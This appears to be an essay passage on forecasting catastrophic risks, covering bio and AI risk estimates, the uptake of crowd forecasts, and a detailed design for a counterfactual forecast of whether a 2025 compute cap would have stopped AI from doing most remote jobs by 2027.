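Waiting until the end of 2028 will do little to show which forecast is more accurate. If no such epidemic occurs, a person who said 0.3% will have given that outcome a 99.7% probability, and a person who said 1.5% will have given it 98.5%, so the odds between the two forecasts will shift by only about 1%. Ten years without such an epidemic, at the same annual risks, would shift the odds by about 11%.

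The forecasts about safeguards are even harder to check. Experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a specified dangerous laboratory task. Their estimate dropped to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models' weights private and protected the models against users who try to get around the safeguards, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these figures, the measures would remove nearly 90% of the increase over the baseline. These forecasts are about as close as the literature comes to answering the regulator's question from the beginning, but none of them was scored. They also depend on whether forecasters pictured governments adopting the measures in calm conditions or after a frightening near miss.

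### Who uses the numbers

Public forecasting platforms produce AI-risk estimates continuously. In the figures Hadshar collected, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3.99% and of extinction at 1.9%. Both estimates fall between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts. Metaculus also offers pairs of conditional questions, which have the same strengths and weaknesses as conditional markets.

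The best-documented use of the tournament's estimates is in research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* weighs the benefits of faster science against the chance that it brings new dangers, and some of its conclusions depend on whether the superforecasters' or the experts' numbers are used. Karger recommends this kind of exercise. Working through a decision at both 0.3% and 3% shows whether the dispute matters for that decision and, if so, how much depends on the unsettled number.

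The tournament's organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, despite their eightfold disagreement about extinction. Karger suspects that the two groups might also agree on many policies, and wonders whether research has focused too much on the probabilities.

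Governments have been reluctant to use crowd forecasts, even when the forecasts can be scored. Karger cites work by Michael Horowitz and coauthors on the US intelligence agencies, which tried crowd forecasting but didn't build it into their regular reporting. Analysts had little to gain by taking part, since a bad forecast could embarrass them and people would forget a good one. Decision makers also wanted reasons, and weren't ready to act on a number from a group of strangers. Karger partly agrees with them, and says there is less evidence that such forecasts are useful than that they are accurate.

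That objection is stronger for counterfactuals. An official can look up how often a forecasting team has been right about elections, but no team has such a record on counterfactual questions, so the official mostly has to judge those forecasts by the reasons given for them.

### Designing a forecast about a compute cap

Suppose that at the start of 2027, a sponsor wants to know whether AI models would have been able to do most remote jobs by the end of that year if governments had capped training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) in 2025. Nobody will observe that world, but the sponsor could pay for a good deal of related work whose results can be checked.

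**Wording.** The question needs a definite cap and a definite test. One version is:

*On July 1, 2025, without warning, every country begins to enforce a limit of 10²⁵ operations on the training of any AI model. The limit counts every stage of training, as well as the training of other models whose outputs serve as training data. Older models that exceed it stay in use, but nobody may train them further or learn from their outputs. Developers may spend freely on research, on smaller models and on running finished ones. Given everything known today, what is the probability that AI systems on sale on December 31, 2027, could have done most remote jobs?*

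The words "without warning" keep forecasters from assuming that governments would have imposed a cap only after a disaster. The phrase "given everything known today" lets them use what researchers actually discovered in 2025 and 2026, but they still have to judge which of those discoveries would have happened without larger training runs.

The sponsor draws 200 remote jobs at random, weighted by how many people do each one. For each job, an employer in the field sets a month's work for an AI system and a typical worker, then judges the results without knowing which is which. The system passes if its work is at least as good as the worker's and costs less than the worker's wages. "Most" means that it passes for more than 100 jobs. The test measures what AI could do, not how many people it has replaced, which would also depend on law and habit. The sponsor can run it on real systems in early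 2028, but has to judge without any score whether it fairly represents remote work.

A panel of thirty-six people would be enough, in three teams of twelve. Each team would include superforecasters, researchers who have trained large models, and economists who study automation. The sponsor should draw the specialists at random from a published list, which would answer one of the criticisms of the 2022 tournament. Fewer of them should drop out during twenty hours of work over two weeks than did during the tournament's four months.

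Forecasters' track records on AI questions should count for more than their general records. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on AI tests between 2021 and 2023. By the second year the researchers had improved, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The sponsor can therefore use past scores to help choose a panel, but has to assume that people who predict real AI progress well can also predict it under a cap.

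Paying the panel $100 an hour costs $72,000. Another $18,000 goes to the most accurate forecasts on questions that resolve, and $10,000 goes to the members of the first two teams who best predict the other team's median on the cap question. The third team can't win that last prize. If its answers to the cap question vary much more than the other teams' answers, the prize is probably part of the reason those teams agree. As in the 2022 tournament, each person's own answer is separate from their prediction of the other team's median and earns nothing.

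| Question | When the answer comes | What the sponsor scores it against | What the sponsor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will real AI systems pass the test? | Early 2028 | The test | That a good forecast of the real world helps with the capped one |
| Will any real system that happens to comply with the cap pass? | Early 2028 | The test and the developer's training records | That the records are complete |
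| How much does a cap slow small research teams? | Mid-2027 | An experiment | That large developers would respond in a similar way |
| What is the other team's median on the cap question? | Within days | That median | That the other team did the research |
| Would systems have passed under the cap? | Never | Nothing | The answer |

The second question in the table is the most informative indicator. If a real system that complies with the cap passes the test, developers in the capped world could very probably have built one too, unless it relied on methods that only larger training runs had revealed. If none passes, that is much weaker evidence that they couldn't have, because developers who couldn't train larger models would have worked harder on small ones.

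Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that a compliant system will pass, and gives the cap question a probability of 95% if one does and 25% overall. That outcome contributes 0.15 × 95% = 14.25 of the 25 percentage points, so more than half of the forecast depends on whether a compliant system passes, which the sponsor will see. If none passes, the forecaster's answer should fall to about 13%.

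For the experiment, the sponsor could give twenty small research groups the same budget for three months and cap each training run in half of the groups, chosen at random, at a tenth of the limit for the others. Panel members would predict how far behthe restricted groups will finish. The experiment would cost far more than the panel, but it is the only part of the design that scores forecasts of what a cap causes.

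A second measurement is how fast developers reduce the compute needed for a given performance. If it falls to a third each year, then by the end of 2027 a capped model could match one that would have taken 16 times as much compute in mid-2025. If it falls to a sixth each year, the factor is 88. Researchers can estimate the actual rate, and the panel can forecast the next estimate. The panel must again judge how much of that progress depended on large training runs, and this is probably the judgment on which its members will disagree most.

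Before anyone forecasts, each person should describe the capped world in a paragraph, so that the organizer can spot anyone who has imagined a ban on AI research or a cap that China ignores. Panel members should then answer the same question for caps of 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who thinks a stricter cap would have made success more likely has either made a mistake or found an unusual argument that the others should hear. The organizer should also ask a random half of the panel for the chance that systems could *not* have done most remote jobs, since the two halves' answers should add up to about 100%.

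In 2028, once the test results are available, the organizer should ask the cap question again and check whether each person revised their answer as they had said they would. If no compliant system has passed and the panel is still split between 10% and 60%, the sponsor should publish both figures and the assumptions about research progress behind them, because an average of 35% would hide the one disagreement that a reader might have the evidence to settle.
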